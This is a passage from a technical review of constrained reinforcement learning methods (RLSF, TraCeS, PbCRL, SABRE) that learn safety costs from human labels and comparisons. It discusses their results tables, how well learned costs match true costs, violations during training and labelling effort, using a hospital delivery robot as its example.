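For $\rho=0.9$, the budget is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. PPO-Lagrangian can train on this without further changes, and no one has to specify a limit on the number of unsafe steps.

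The new constraint is stricter than the original. Suppose that out of 100 deliveries, 95 have a predicted probability of 1 and 5 have a probability of 0.01. The mean is 0.9505, well above the target. But each of those five deliveries has a cost of $-\log 0.01=4.6$, so the average cost is $0.05\times 4.6=0.23$, more than twice the budget, and the policy is rejected during training. The budget allows at most two such deliveries in 100.

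The constraint becomes stricter as the network becomes more confident about bad runs. If the bad deliveries had probabilities of 0.001, the budget would allow only one bad delivery in 100. If the network were completely certain about every bad run, the budget would allow practically none. The 0.9 threshold is therefore only loosely connected to what training enforces. Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of the inequality is at most the variance of the predicted probabilities divided by twice the square of the lowest one. In the example, this limit is 233, while the true gap is 0.18. They acknowledge that the limit is a worst case and becomes looser over long runs.

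The extra caution seems useful. Low and Kumar used the same inequality in their earlier method, also with a target of 90%, and compared it with a version that adjusted the multiplier using the exact constraint. With simulated labels, the exact version missed the target in all seven locomotion and Bullet Safety Gym tasks they plotted, because its multiplier stayed too low.

However, the inequality gives protection only if the predicted probabilities are right. If the network gives an unacceptable run a probability of 1, that run has zero cost. RLSF's theory establishes the direction of its errors, given correct labels, while TraCeS has no equivalent result. Even if everything works as intended, a target of 0.9 permits one unacceptable run in ten. A hospital robot that makes 40 deliveries a day could have four unacceptable ones every day. Raising the target to 0.99 would cut the budget to 0.01.

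### TraCeS on 12 tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with eight seeds each. A run was acceptable if its total cost stayed below 25. A program supplied the labels at every 20th step, or every fifth step in the shorter tasks. The table gives the reward and then the cost for seven of the tasks. The oracle is PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. The available RLSF code does not support AntRun.

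| Task | Oracle | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6, 21.5 | 41.9, 1.6 | 43.2, 16.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8 | 17.4, 11.3 |
| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,578, 20.4 | 1,611, 17.1 |
| Ant | 3,313, 14.4 | 2,221, 5.8 | 2,885, 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008, 2.1 | 2,469, 0.5 | 2,373, 22.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3 | 2,211, 24.1 |
| AntRun | 684, 25.4 | not tested | 591, 21.4 |

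TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, while the oracle exceeded it on five. The oracle's multiplier pushes the cost towards the limit but can leave it on either side, so part of TraCeS's advantage probably comes from its stricter budget. A simpler method with the same information learns a cost and a threshold separately. It has the same shift problem as comparisons and exceeded the limit on seven tasks.

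TraCeS earned 79% of the oracle's reward on HalfCheetah, 82% on Walker2d, 86% on AntRun and 87% on Ant. Greater safety doesn't explain the gap on HalfCheetah, because the oracle's cost there was about a tenth of TraCeS's. RLSF also earned more reward at lower cost than TraCeS on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, though it had access to the threshold and used more labelled runs (about 15,200 against 5,700 on Walker2d).

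In these tests, RLSF's average cost exceeded the limit only on CarCircle1, where it was 33.8. The standard deviation across seeds was 41.7, so some seeds must have gone far over the limit while others stayed well below it. The excess of 8.8 is less than one standard error, so the result is better evidence that RLSF is unstable on this task than that it is unsafe on average. RLSF's guarantee that it can only overstate the cost also does not hold with these labels. A run could contain more than 20 unsafe steps and still count as acceptable, so some segments labelled safe contained unsafe steps.

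TraCeS aims for 90% of runs to be acceptable, but the reported figures are average costs. Its average cost in the BallRun task was 24.7, which could mean that almost every run came in just under 25 or that nearly half went over. The averages therefore don't establish whether TraCeS met its target.

The results also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. With one label at the end of each run and 5,000 labelled runs, the average cost rose to 50.8 on HalfCheetah and 26.6 on AntRun, though it stayed below 25 on Ant and CarRun. With 1,000 labelled runs, the cost on Walker2d went over the limit when checkpoints were 40 steps apart instead of 20. Training on earlier recordings was less important. Without it, TraCeS stayed under the limit on all four tasks tested but earned less reward.

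Labelling checkpoints might not take a person much extra work. Since a violation is irreversible, a nurse would only have to mark when a delivery became unacceptable, and a program could fill in the other labels. But to copy the simulated labels, the nurse would have to count 25 separate unsafe steps. Real judgements of acceptability would probably rest on a general impression, and it is unclear how well the method would learn from such judgements.

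### The human study on HalfCheetah

Low and colleagues also ran a small test with human labels. HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, had to stay upright for 150 steps, and an annotator labelled a run as a violation if it fell forwards or backwards. Each method trained on 100 labelled runs per seed, with three seeds. The researchers switched off the task reward, so the policy learned from the safety labels alone. The annotator then judged ten new runs per seed without knowing which method had produced them.

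| Method | Runs without a fall | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 |
| Separate cost and threshold | 33.3% | 26.2 |

With 30 runs per method, these percentages are 20, 15 and 10 runs. TraCeS and RLSF differ by five runs, or about 1.3 standard errors even if we treat runs from the same seed as independent. One run in three still ended in a fall, compared with the target of at most one in ten.

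The study shows that a person's labels can train the method, but its task is easier than the corridor problem in two ways. A fall is obvious on video, while a nurse would find it harder to judge whether a robot came too close to a patient. The study also uses no task reward, so the robot gains nothing by taking risks, whereas the corridor robot earns more reward by hurrying.

### Learning from recordings alone

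RLSF and TraCeS both need new labels as the robot's behaviour changes. A hospital may have only old recordings, some of which end where a supervisor pressed stop. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) turn each stop into costs for the steps before it. They train a network to predict from the steps so far whether a run will end in a stop. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction.

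Suppose the prediction for a delivery goes from 0 to 0.1 when the robot enters a crowded corridor, to 0.5 when it speeds up, and to 0.9 when it heads for a gap between two people. Then the supervisor presses stop. The three steps cost 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and a correction of 0.1 at the end brings the total to 1, the cost of one stopped run. Because every run's total stays the same, every policy's average cost does too, and the same policies meet the threshold.

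This equivalence holds however bad the predictions are, so it doesn't guarantee that the costs are assigned to the right steps. For example, a network that always predicted 0 would leave the whole cost on the last step. Spreading the cost helps in practice because the algorithm gets a signal at many steps instead of one and can recognise danger earlier.

Gelo and colleagues tested their method in simulated highway driving and arm reaching, with a program generating the stops. They report roughly five times fewer violations than their baselines, which included training on the stop signal alone and a classifier that, much like RLSF, partly scores a step by whether it appears in unsafe runs. They did not compare the method with RLSF or TraCeS. They trained several policies with different cost budgets and evaluated the one with the fewest violations, which would be as hard for a hospital as choosing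 PreSa's settings. In the driving task, moving the stop by up to 15 steps affected their method less than the baselines, which is encouraging because people react late.

SafeMIL needs even less labelling. Burnwal and colleagues start with a few runs marked as bad and a large collection with no labels. They repeatedly draw a group of bad runs and a group of unlabelled ones, and train a cost for each step so that the bad group has the higher average total. If 30% of the unlabelled runs are good, a group of ten contains at least one good run 97% of the time, so its average should usually be lower than that of a bad group. The robot then imitates the unlabelled runs with low learned costs. Comparing groups ranks the runs but does not show where the limit of acceptable behaviour lies.

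Gelo and colleagues point out that their method finds statistical associations, not causes, and the same is true of the other methods. If near misses happen mostly during visiting hours, when the area around the lifts is crowded, the network may put a cost on approaching the lifts even though the robot's speed was the problem. More recordings from the same hours would reinforce the mistake. Recordings of the robot passing the lifts slowly in a crowd, and quickly when nobody is there, would help separate the effect of speed from that of approaching the lifts.

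## Turning safety comparisons into a cost of the right size

RLSF and TraCeS learn a cost from safety labels alone. Comparisons also let the nurse say which of two unsafe deliveries was worse, which labels leave out. But a learned cost can rank every delivery correctly and still make the robot unsafe. The constraint limits the average cost, which depends on how bad the worst deliveries are, and a ranking may not determine that.

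### One ranking, two averages

Suppose the hospital allows an average of 20 unsafe steps per delivery, and a policy makes ten deliveries. Nine have a cost of about 10. In the tenth, the robot gets stuck in a crowd, and the cost is 150. The average is

$$\frac{9\times 10+150}{10}=24,$$

which is over the limit. Now suppose a learned cost function gets the nine ordinary deliveries right but gives the tenth a cost of 60. The average is then 15, and training accepts the policy. The learned cost still ranks the tenth delivery last and puts every delivery on the correct side of 20, so it agrees with every correct comparison and every correct label.

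The error changes how often the robot is allowed to get stuck. If it gets stuck in a share $p$ of deliveries, the true constraint is $150p+10(1-p)\le 20$, which allows at most one such delivery in 14. With a learned cost of 60 instead of 150, the constraint allows one in five.

The size of each cost matters because a policy's deliveries vary and the constraint averages over their outcomes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example with rewards. A robot can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes are the same whether the prize is 11 or 9, because in both cases winning beats playing safe and playing safe beats losing. But the gamble is worth 0.5 on average with a prize of 11 and −0.5 with a prize of 9, so the robot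 should gamble only when the prize is 11. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that error-free comparisons carry too little information to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for language models: no algorithm that uses only rankings can always select the model people like best, because rankings do not show how a gain on one prompt compares in value with a loss on another.

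Rankings can still give some information about the size of a cost. If the nurse considers one collision worse than three near misses but better than four, its cost must lie between that of three and four near misses. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete, error-free ranking determines the reward up to its scale in some environments, but little more than the order in others. For a rare, severe event, the nurse would need to compare it with runs that are nearly as bad, and the recordings may not contain any.

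In theory, how often people disagree also reveals the size of a cost difference under the Bradley–Terry model, but only when the difference is small. The model predicts 99.3% agreement for a difference of 5 and 99.995% for a difference of 10. In the example, the tenth delivery is 140 worse than the others under the true cost and 50 worse under the learned one. The model predicts practically unanimous answers for both, so no realistic number of comparisons would distinguish the two costs.

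Engineers could ask about risk directly, such as whether the nurse would prefer a robot that has three near misses in every delivery or one that has a collision in one delivery out of ten. Skalse and colleagues prove that consistent answers to such questions determine the relative sizes of the differences between trajectories, but people may find it hard to answer consistently.

Another option is to limit the share of deliveries whose cost exceeds 20. That share is one in ten whether the worst delivery costs 60 or 150. *SteinGate* (2026) describes a related method that converts each run's total cost into a bounded risk of failure before averaging. Both methods make the constraint less sensitive to the difference between a bad delivery and a disastrous one.

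### How PbCRL learns a cost

Li and colleagues keep the average constraint and try to correct the learned costs. They argue that true safety costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is still among the obstacles, so one accident tends to lead to others. They call this a chain reaction. They argue that the standard Bradley–Terry model produces a more symmetric spread of costs, which understates the costs of the worst runs and therefore the average cost.

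The loss formula makes this plausible. With the limit at zero, a safe run with a learned cost of −3 and an unsafe run with a learned cost of 3 have the same loss, 0.05. Moving either run further from zero reduces its loss very little, so training on the labels does little to push the worst runs much further from zero than the safest ones.

Their method is called PbCRL (preference-based constrained reinforcement learning). It trains a network that gives each step a cost, using pairs of trajectories that each come with one safety comparison and two safety labels. The comparison loss is the usual Bradley–Terry one. The label loss uses the imaginary threshold trajectory to place the limit at zero, but adds a margin $\delta$ for unsafe trajectories:

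$$L_{\text{label}}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(-\hat C(\tau)) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is safe,}\\[2pt] -\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau)-\delta) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues call the region between 0 and $\delta$ the dead zone. Without the margin, training is fairly satisfied once an unsafe trajectory is above zero. With it, training keeps pushing until the cost is above $\delta$, and continues more weakly after that. The strength of the push is the size of the gradient,

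$$\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \hat C}\right|=\sigma(\delta-\hat C).$$

For an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 0, this is 0.50 without a margin and 0.73 with $\delta=1$. At a cost of 3, it is 0.05 without a margin and 0.12 with $\delta=1$.

The constraint still requires the average cost to be at most zero, so raising the cost of unsafe runs makes it stricter. If safe deliveries have a cost of −3 and unsafe ones a cost of 3, up to half the deliveries can be unsafe. If the margin raises the cost of unsafe deliveries to 4, at most three in seven, or 43%, can be unsafe.

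The comparison and label losses have equal weight. Since each pair has two labels and one comparison, comparisons are less likely to outweigh a label than in the example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which had two comparisons for every label.

A third term rewards the network for spreading out its costs:

$$L_{\text{SNR}}=-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)}{H}.$$

In the SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) term, the variance of the learned costs in a batch serves as the signal, and $H$, the entropy of the comparison answers, serves as the noise. If the order within each pair is random, about half the answers favour the first trajectory and $H$ stays near 0.69, so the term essentially rewards variance.

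Spread in the costs helps because the robot learns from differences between them. If every delivery had the same learned cost, the robot could not tell which actions to change. Li and colleagues prove that the variance of the costs sets an upper limit on the size of the policy's cost gradient, but raising that limit does not guarantee a more useful gradient. Doubling every cost quadruples the variance without adding any information, so the weight $\zeta$ has to be small, and they set it to 0.001.

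### Stored data first, fresh labels later

PbCRL trains the cost network in two stages. The first uses stored trajectories, with $\delta$ fixed. In the second, PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy on the learned cost, and the simulated judge occasionally labels a small batch of new trajectories so that the network can learn from the current policy's behaviour.

Li and colleagues also use the fresh labels to adjust the margin $\delta$. They compare the share of new trajectories that the network predicts to be unsafe with the share that the judge labels unsafe. If the judge labels 10% unsafe, the margin should grow when the network predicts 5% and shrink when it predicts 20%. They write this rule as gradient descent on the squared difference between the two shares. However, the predicted share is a count that does not contain $\delta$, so engineers need some approximation to implement the rule.

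This check also cannot detect the error in the ten deliveries. One delivery in ten is unsafe under both the true and learned costs, so the unsafe shares match even though the average cost is wrong by 9.

The stored trajectories come from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which trains on the true cost in the paper's other experiments. Such an agent spends much of its training near the cost limit, which probably gives the network a useful mix of safe and unsafe examples. A hospital that doesn't know the cost has no such agent, and its records might contain few runs near the limit.

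### What the proof establishes

Li and colleagues prove the benefit of the margin in three steps. First, the margin strengthens the training updates that raise the cost of every unsafe trajectory. Second, with the same starting cost and learning rate, each unsafe trajectory therefore has a higher cost after any number of training steps than it would without the margin. Third, more trajectories then have costs above any given positive value, which they describe as recovering the heavy tail.

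The proof compares training with a margin to training without one. It doesn't use the true costs, so it shows that the margin makes the tail heavier, but not that it brings the tail closer to the true one. A larger $\delta$ always makes the tail heavier still, even when it is already too heavy. The proof also covers only the label loss and treats each trajectory's cost as a separate number. In practice, a single network produces all the costs, so raising one can change many others.

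In the setting of the proof, the margin adds at most $\delta$ to any unsafe trajectory. Training starts from the same point as it would without the margin and proceeds in the same way, but the target is $\delta$ higher. With $\delta=1$, a delivery that exceeded the limit by one step and one that exceeded it by 130 each gain less than 1. The margin makes unsafe runs in general count for more, but information about which were worst has to come from the comparisons.

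### Results on six tasks

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with the oracle (PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost), RLSF and plain Bradley–Terry on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with simulated labels and five random seeds each. Plain Bradley–Terry uses the cost loss that Dai and colleagues designed for chatbots, without the margin or the spread term. The table lists the return, then the true cost.

| Task (limit) | Oracle | PbCRL | RLSF | Plain Bradley–Terry |
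|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 5.8, 8.2 | 24.3, 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 1.1, 20.1 | 4.1, 41.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | −2.0, 4.3 | 9.0, 50.8 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619, 4.8 | 2,367, 4.7 | 2,084, 3.3 | 2,494, 5.6 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057, 4.9 | 2,659, 4.6 | 2,415, 3.7 | 2,807, 4.9 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876, 5.0 | 5,247, 4.9 | 4,816, 4.1 | 5,948, 5.9 |

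PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks. It earned at least 87% of the oracle's return on every task except Push, where it earned 67%. Plain Bradley–Terry exceeded the limit on five tasks, including by 35% on Goal and 27% on Button. On Walker2d it stayed within the limit and earned more than PbCRL, so it does not always understate costs.

In a second set of runs, Li and colleagues gave every task a limit of 20. Plain Bradley–Terry exceeded the limit on all six tasks. PbCRL exceeded it slightly on two, HalfCheetah (20.3) and Push (20.7).

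The cost networks provide the most direct evidence that ranking and classification are not enough. On Button, the plain Bradley–Terry network was right 82% of the time, compared with 80% for PbCRL's, yet the plain model's policy had a true cost of 50.8 against a limit of 40. Its average learned cost was −0.5, just inside the learned limit of zero, so the policy satisfied the constraint it was trained on, but that constraint was too loose.

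Li and colleagues compared whole distributions of costs using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to be moved to match another. On Goal, the distance from the true distribution was 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for plain Bradley–Terry and 68.1 for RLSF. The methods ranked in the same order on Push and Button, and on all three tasks, methods with smaller distances had final costs closer to the limit.

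The driving experiments fit this explanation less well. When a car had to get past a blocked road, the distances were nearly equal, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for plain Bradley–Terry. Yet PbCRL's policy had a cost of 0.07, within the limit of 0.1, while the plain model's policy exceeded the limit. Either a very small difference in the distribution matters a lot in this task, or something other than the shape of the tail makes PbCRL safer there.

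The costs in the table are also averages over runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measure the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, which would be 150 for the ten deliveries. They tested five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks to find policies that meet the limit on average but exceed it in those worst runs. A PbCRL policy that averages 18.5 on Goal could be one of these, because PbCRL is designed to estimate the average cost correctly and does not separately limit the cost of the worst runs.

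### Choosing the margin

Li and colleagues tried four starting values of $\delta$ on two tasks.

| Margin | Goal (20): return, cost | Distance from true costs | Push (35): return, cost | Distance from true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6, 28.1 | 38.9 | 4.2, 42.5 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 24.8, 27.5 | 33.5 | 3.8, 40.3 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 23.4, 18.5 | 16.8 | 3.2, 34.9 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 22.5, 16.5 | 29.1 | 3.0, 30.9 | 23.6 |

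Without the margin, the cost on Goal was about as high as with plain Bradley–Terry. The margin therefore seems responsible for most of the safety gain, and the spread term and fresh labels cannot replace it.

Li and colleagues chose a margin of $\delta=1$ because it matched the true costs most closely and gave the best balance of return and safety. Both criteria require the true cost, but a hospital would have only labels and comparisons. The network's accuracy would be a poor guide to choosing the margin. On Goal, accuracy rose from 84% with no margin to 87% with a margin of 1 and 88% with a margin of 2, although a margin of 2 matched the true costs less well than a margin of 1.

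The table suggests that for Goal and Push, it is much better to set the margin too high than too low. Doubling the margin from 1 to 2 reduced the return by only 4% on Goal and about 8% on Push, while a margin of 0.1 left the robot well over the limit on both.

These results also raise doubts about the automatic adjustment of $\delta$. If $\delta$ continued to adapt after the first stage in these runs, the adaptation did little to correct a bad starting value. On Goal, runs that started with $\delta$ at 0.1 ended with a cost of 27.5, and runs that started at 1 ended with 18.5.

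Fresh labels had a smaller effect. When Li and colleagues trained the cost network on stored data alone, the robot's cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, slightly over the limits of 20 and 35. Adding the second stage lowered the costs to 18.5 and 34.9, but it also lowered the returns, from 24.8 to 23.4 on Goal and from 3.8 to 3.2 on Push. Fresh labels were a tenth of the total, so the second stage can remove a small excess with fairly little extra labelling.

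The spread term mainly affected how quickly the cost fell during training and the final return. Without it, the cost on Goal was 24.8 halfway through training, against 18.4 with the chosen weight. The final costs were almost the same, at 18.4 and 18.5, but the final return was 20.7 without the term and 23.4 with it. A weight ten times larger made training unstable, and the return fell to 6.5. Here too, the true cost helped show which setting worked.

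### Why RLSF did so badly on Goal

RLSF's return of 5.8 on Goal is surprising. In the experiments by Chirra and colleagues, it earned 24.7, close to the oracle's return, with the same Point robot on the same task.

The most likely reason is segment length. Chirra and colleagues labelled every step on Goal, and RLSF did much worse when they tried longer segments. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's poor results in their own tests to labels that cover whole trajectories.

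The learned costs in the later experiments fit this account. On Goal, RLSF's policy had a true cost of 8.2 but a learned cost of 89.5, far above the limit of 20 that training applied to the learned cost. While the learned cost stays over the limit, the multiplier keeps rising and the task reward counts for less. This would also explain the negative return on Button.

HalfCheetah and Walker2d are a useful check because Chirra and colleagues also used whole-run labels on them. RLSF earned about 80% of the oracle's return on these tasks in the later experiments, compared with 76% and 94% in the original ones. These results are broadly similar, whereas the two teams' results differ greatly on tasks where only one team used long segments.

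The stricter limit on Goal, 20 instead of 40, explains little, since the oracle still earned 23.5 under it. The amount of labelling matters more, and it is closely tied to segment length. Li and colleagues allowed each method 20,000 queries, which would cover 20 runs if each step label counted as one query, while Chirra and colleagues labelled thousands of runs. The comparison is informative for someone limited to 20,000 queries, but it doesn't show that RLSF fails when it gets the labels it was designed for. Segment length is the best-supported explanation, but it is untested because Li and colleagues did not run RLSF with step labels.

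Raising the cost limit can also correct for an overstated cost. Chirra and colleagues tried this on Car Circle, where larger increases led to better performance. RLSF's guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the amount by which the learned cost overstates the true cost. Measuring that amount requires the true cost, so this correction has the same weakness as choosing $\delta$.

### When some of the labels are wrong

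The main results use error-free labels, but Li and colleagues separately tested noisy ones. On Goal, PbCRL's distance from the true costs rose from 16.8 without noise to 24.5 with 5% noise and 36.8 with 10%. Plain Bradley–Terry was worse at each of these levels, with distances of 42.7, 53.4 and 60.1. With 30% noise, PbCRL lost its advantage, with a distance of 82.8 against 79.6 for Bradley–Terry. In the driving task with the blocked road, the two methods had similar distances at every noise level.

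A distance of 36.8 is almost the same as the 38.9 that PbCRL had with clean labels and no margin, when the robot's cost was 28. If distance predicts safety as well as Li and colleagues suggest, 10% noise could put the robot back over the limit. However, the noise test measured only the distances, not the true costs of the resulting policies.

PbCRL's only experiment with human labels used chatbot answers from the Safe RLHF dataset. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL's answers won 82% of comparisons for harmlessness and Safe RLHF's won 77%. A nurse watching robots might miss the same kind of danger every time, which would make the costs of those runs too low. A margin helps only if someone has labelled those runs unsafe.

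## Violations during training and which trajectories to label

The cost network needs examples of both safe and unsafe runs, and a nurse can usually label a run unsafe only after it has happened. A robot that learns by trial and error therefore produces its unsafe examples by having accidents. If the nurse labels 4,000 deliveries during training, about as many runs as RLSF used for HalfCheetah, and 30% are unsafe, then 1,200 deliveries will have involved a violation. A violation in the simulator was a two-legged runner going too fast, but in a hospital some of the 1,200 would be collisions with patients.

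The robot can also act unsafely during deliveries that nobody labels. Low and colleagues trained their HalfCheetah policies for 10 million steps, or 10,000 runs, and labelled about 2,700 runs, leaving 7,300 unlabelled. Choosing well which deliveries to label saves the nurse's time, but the robot still makes the rest. For the corridor robot, 10 million steps would be about 16,700 deliveries and 278 hours of driving. If it averaged exactly 5 unsafe steps per delivery throughout training, it would meet its limit but still take about 83,000 unsafe steps.

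### Final cost and total violations

If training consists of $M$ runs, the total number of unsafe steps is

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{M} C(\tau_i).$$

The total cost during training is the area under a graph of cost against runs, while the final policy's cost is the height of the graph at its right-hand end. The papers on RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL all plot the cost or violation rate during training, but their tables report the final policy's cost, not the total number of violations during training. Low and colleagues, for example, tested each finished policy on 100 new runs. They acknowledge that TraCeS aims to satisfy the constraint eventually, and that early exploration can be unsafe until the cost network and the policy settle down.

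Chirra and colleagues plot the violation rate, the share of steps that are unsafe, during training in three driving scenarios. They report that RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. But the car started with a random policy, so nearly every early run must have contained a violation. RLSF requests most of its labels early, so many of the 6,242 runs labelled in the blocked-road scenario probably came from this stage. Knowing the true cost would not have prevented these violations, because an untrained policy also has to learn how steering affects the car.

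Li and colleagues report PbCRL's cost on Goal halfway through training and at the end, for four weights of the term that spreads out the learned costs. The cost limit is 20.

| Weight of the spread term | Cost halfway | Cost at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| 0.00001 | 24.5 | 19.2 |
| 0.001 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 17.9 | 21.9 |

The robot with the largest weight had the lowest cost halfway through training but was the only one over the limit at the end. The first and third robots finished with almost the same cost, but probably had different numbers of collisions during training. If the second half of training took 5,000 runs and the costs changed linearly, the first robot had about 108,000 collisions in that half and the third about 92,000. These estimates exclude the first half, when the robots were least skilled.

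The Lagrange multiplier also contains some information about the total. With the simple update rule, each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta$ times the excess over the limit, so adding up $K$ updates from $\lambda=0$ gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar C_k-d)\le\frac{\lambda_K}{\eta},$$

where $\bar C_k$ is the average cost per run before update $k$. In the corridor example, the robot was 10 over, then 4 over, then 2 under, a net excess of 12, and the multiplier ended at 1.2 with $\eta=0.1$. Papers could therefore publish the final multiplier as a ceiling on the net excess. It would be a rough guide, because careful periods cancel out dangerous ones, and with a learned cost the sum counts learned violations instead of true ones.

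The training graphs don't show every violation. PbCRL's stored runs came from another robot, which had its own accidents while it trained. Low and colleagues also prepared TraCeS and RLSF with existing recordings. They point out that RLSF collects the runs it labels in a separate copy of the environment, while TraCeS labels runs that the robot makes for training anyway. A physical robot would have to make extra deliveries for RLSF to label.

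### Showing the nurse unfamiliar runs

RLSF shows the evaluator a run only if it contains enough unfamiliar states, because a cost network is expected to make more mistakes in situations it has not been trained on. Chirra and colleagues confirmed that the network's predictions were less accurate on unfamiliar runs.

Exact states almost never repeat, so the method needs a way to treat similar ones as the same. It multiplies the robot's readings by a fixed matrix of random numbers and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives each state a short code of pluses and minuses. If the readings from two states, taken as vectors, differ in direction by an angle $\theta$, the chance that all $n$ signs agree is

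$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^n .$$

With 20 signs, two states share a code 57% of the time if they are 5 degrees apart and 0.3% of the time if they are 45 degrees apart. A state is unfamiliar if no labelled run contains its code. After the evaluator labels a run, all its codes become familiar, so the number of questions falls during training without a preset schedule.

Chirra and colleagues compared this rule with choosing runs at random and with choosing the runs where the network was least certain whether steps were safe. The other methods could label 2,000 runs, either at a steady pace or mostly early in training. Choosing uncertain runs worked better than choosing at random, and labeling mostly early worked better than labeling at a steady pace. The unfamiliarity rule beat all of them with about 1,950 labeled runs, in a comparison that used three random seeds. In a second test,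 on a cart balancing a pole, the rule used about 3,600 labeled runs and the others could use 4,000.

The rule has a weakness when one label covers a whole run, because it checks whether the nurse has labelled a state before but not whether those labels are consistent. In the example where RLSF wrongly treats the area by the lifts as dangerous, labelling more safe deliveries past the lifts would correct the mistake. But labelled runs already include that area, so the nurse will not see those deliveries unless they contain something else new.

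### Choosing the least stable estimates

TraCeS selects runs by how uncertain its own cost estimates are. For each step, the network produces a range of possible costs, with a mean $m_t$ and a variance $v_t$. The score of a run is the standard deviation of its total cost divided by the mean:

$$\text{score}(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t v_t}}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

The nurse labels the runs with the highest scores. Suppose one delivery has an estimated total of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and another has 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.11, so the nurse labels the first, although the second is far more likely to be unsafe. The rule also favours runs whose cost is concentrated in a few steps. If each step's standard deviation equals its mean, a run with all its cost in one step scores 1, while one with the same cost spread evenly over 100 steps scores 0.1.

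Low and colleagues describe the score as a lightweight proxy for uncertainty. It uses a single network's estimates, so if the network confidently assigns a hazard a low cost, the nurse may never be asked to label it.

To test the rule, they limited TraCeS to 1,000 labelled runs on each of 12 tasks and compared it with random selection. The average cost stayed within the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks with the rule, but random selection exceeded it on Hopper (31.1) and BallRun (30.8). The Hopper excess is less than one standard error because results varied widely across the eight seeds, while the BallRun excess is almost three. The rule earned more reward than random selection on ten tasks but had a higher cost on five, so it is not simply more cautious. On Hopper and BallRun, its cost also reached the limit sooner and fluctuated less, which should mean fewer violations during training.

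### How many hours the labels take

The table assumes the nurse needs one minute to watch and judge a run, and one second to label a single step. The TraCeS figures leave out the recordings used to prepare its network.

| Method and task | Runs labelled | Each label covers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF, Point Circle | 890 | the whole run | 15 |
| RLSF, HalfCheetah | 4,113 | the whole run | 69 |
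| RLSF, blocked road | 6,242 | one of 100 steps | 173 |
| RLSF, Car Push | 3,368 | one of 1,000 steps | 936 |
| TraCeS, HalfCheetah | 2,749 | the run up to a checkpoint | 46 |
| TraCeS, CarRun | 8,832 | the run up to a checkpoint | 147 |
| TraCeS with a fixed budget | 1,000 | the run up to a checkpoint | 17 |

PbCRL's 20,000 queries would take 667 hours if each query is a pair of runs, or 222 hours if the comparison and the two safety labels count as three queries.

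A hospital could manage 17 hours of labelling, but the loss of performance varies by task. Compared with the full number of labels, a budget of 1,000 runs reduced TraCeS's reward by 25% on Walker2d and by less than 1% on CarRun. A fixed budget also makes the amount of labelling predictable. RLSF labels every run that is unfamiliar enough, so its total depends on how the robot explores. On Walker2d, it labelled about 4,200 runs in the original experiments and 15,200 in those of Low and colleagues, which used a different limit and labelling scheme. At one minute per run, labelling would take 70 hours in the first case and 254 in the second.

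Labelling faster could do more harm than good if it leads to mistakes. Low and colleagues flipped some of the labels in four tasks, again with 1,000 labelled runs. With 5% of labels wrong, the average cost on Hopper rose from 18.0 to 33.9, while the other three tasks stayed within the limit. With 20% wrong, three of the four exceeded it, two only slightly. The errors were random rather than repeated oversights of one kind of hazard.

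### Asking before acting

A robot can collect unsafe labels without doing anything unsafe by asking a person about actions it hasn't taken. For example, a robot standing near a patient can ask whether it would be safe to speed up, and a "no" gives it an unsafe example without harming anyone. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) used this idea in SABRE, an algorithm introduced in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. SABRE collects states while acting safely, and between runs it asks a person about actions it could have taken in those states.

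Suppose the engineers know that driving fast is unsafe within some distance of a person, but not what that distance is. The nurse has said that it would be safe at 1.6 metres and unsafe at 0.4 metres. The threshold could be anywhere between the two, so the robot may drive fast only where every possible threshold allows it, which is at 1.6 metres or more. To learn more, it drives slowly to 1 metre from someone, which is safe, and later asks the nurse whether it could have driven fast there. If the nurse says yes, the uncertain range shrinks to between 0.4 and 1 metre. Ten questions that each halve the range would reduce it from 1.2 metres to about a millimetre.

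SABRE does this for more complicated rules:

1. Find the policies that every remaining candidate rule considers safe.
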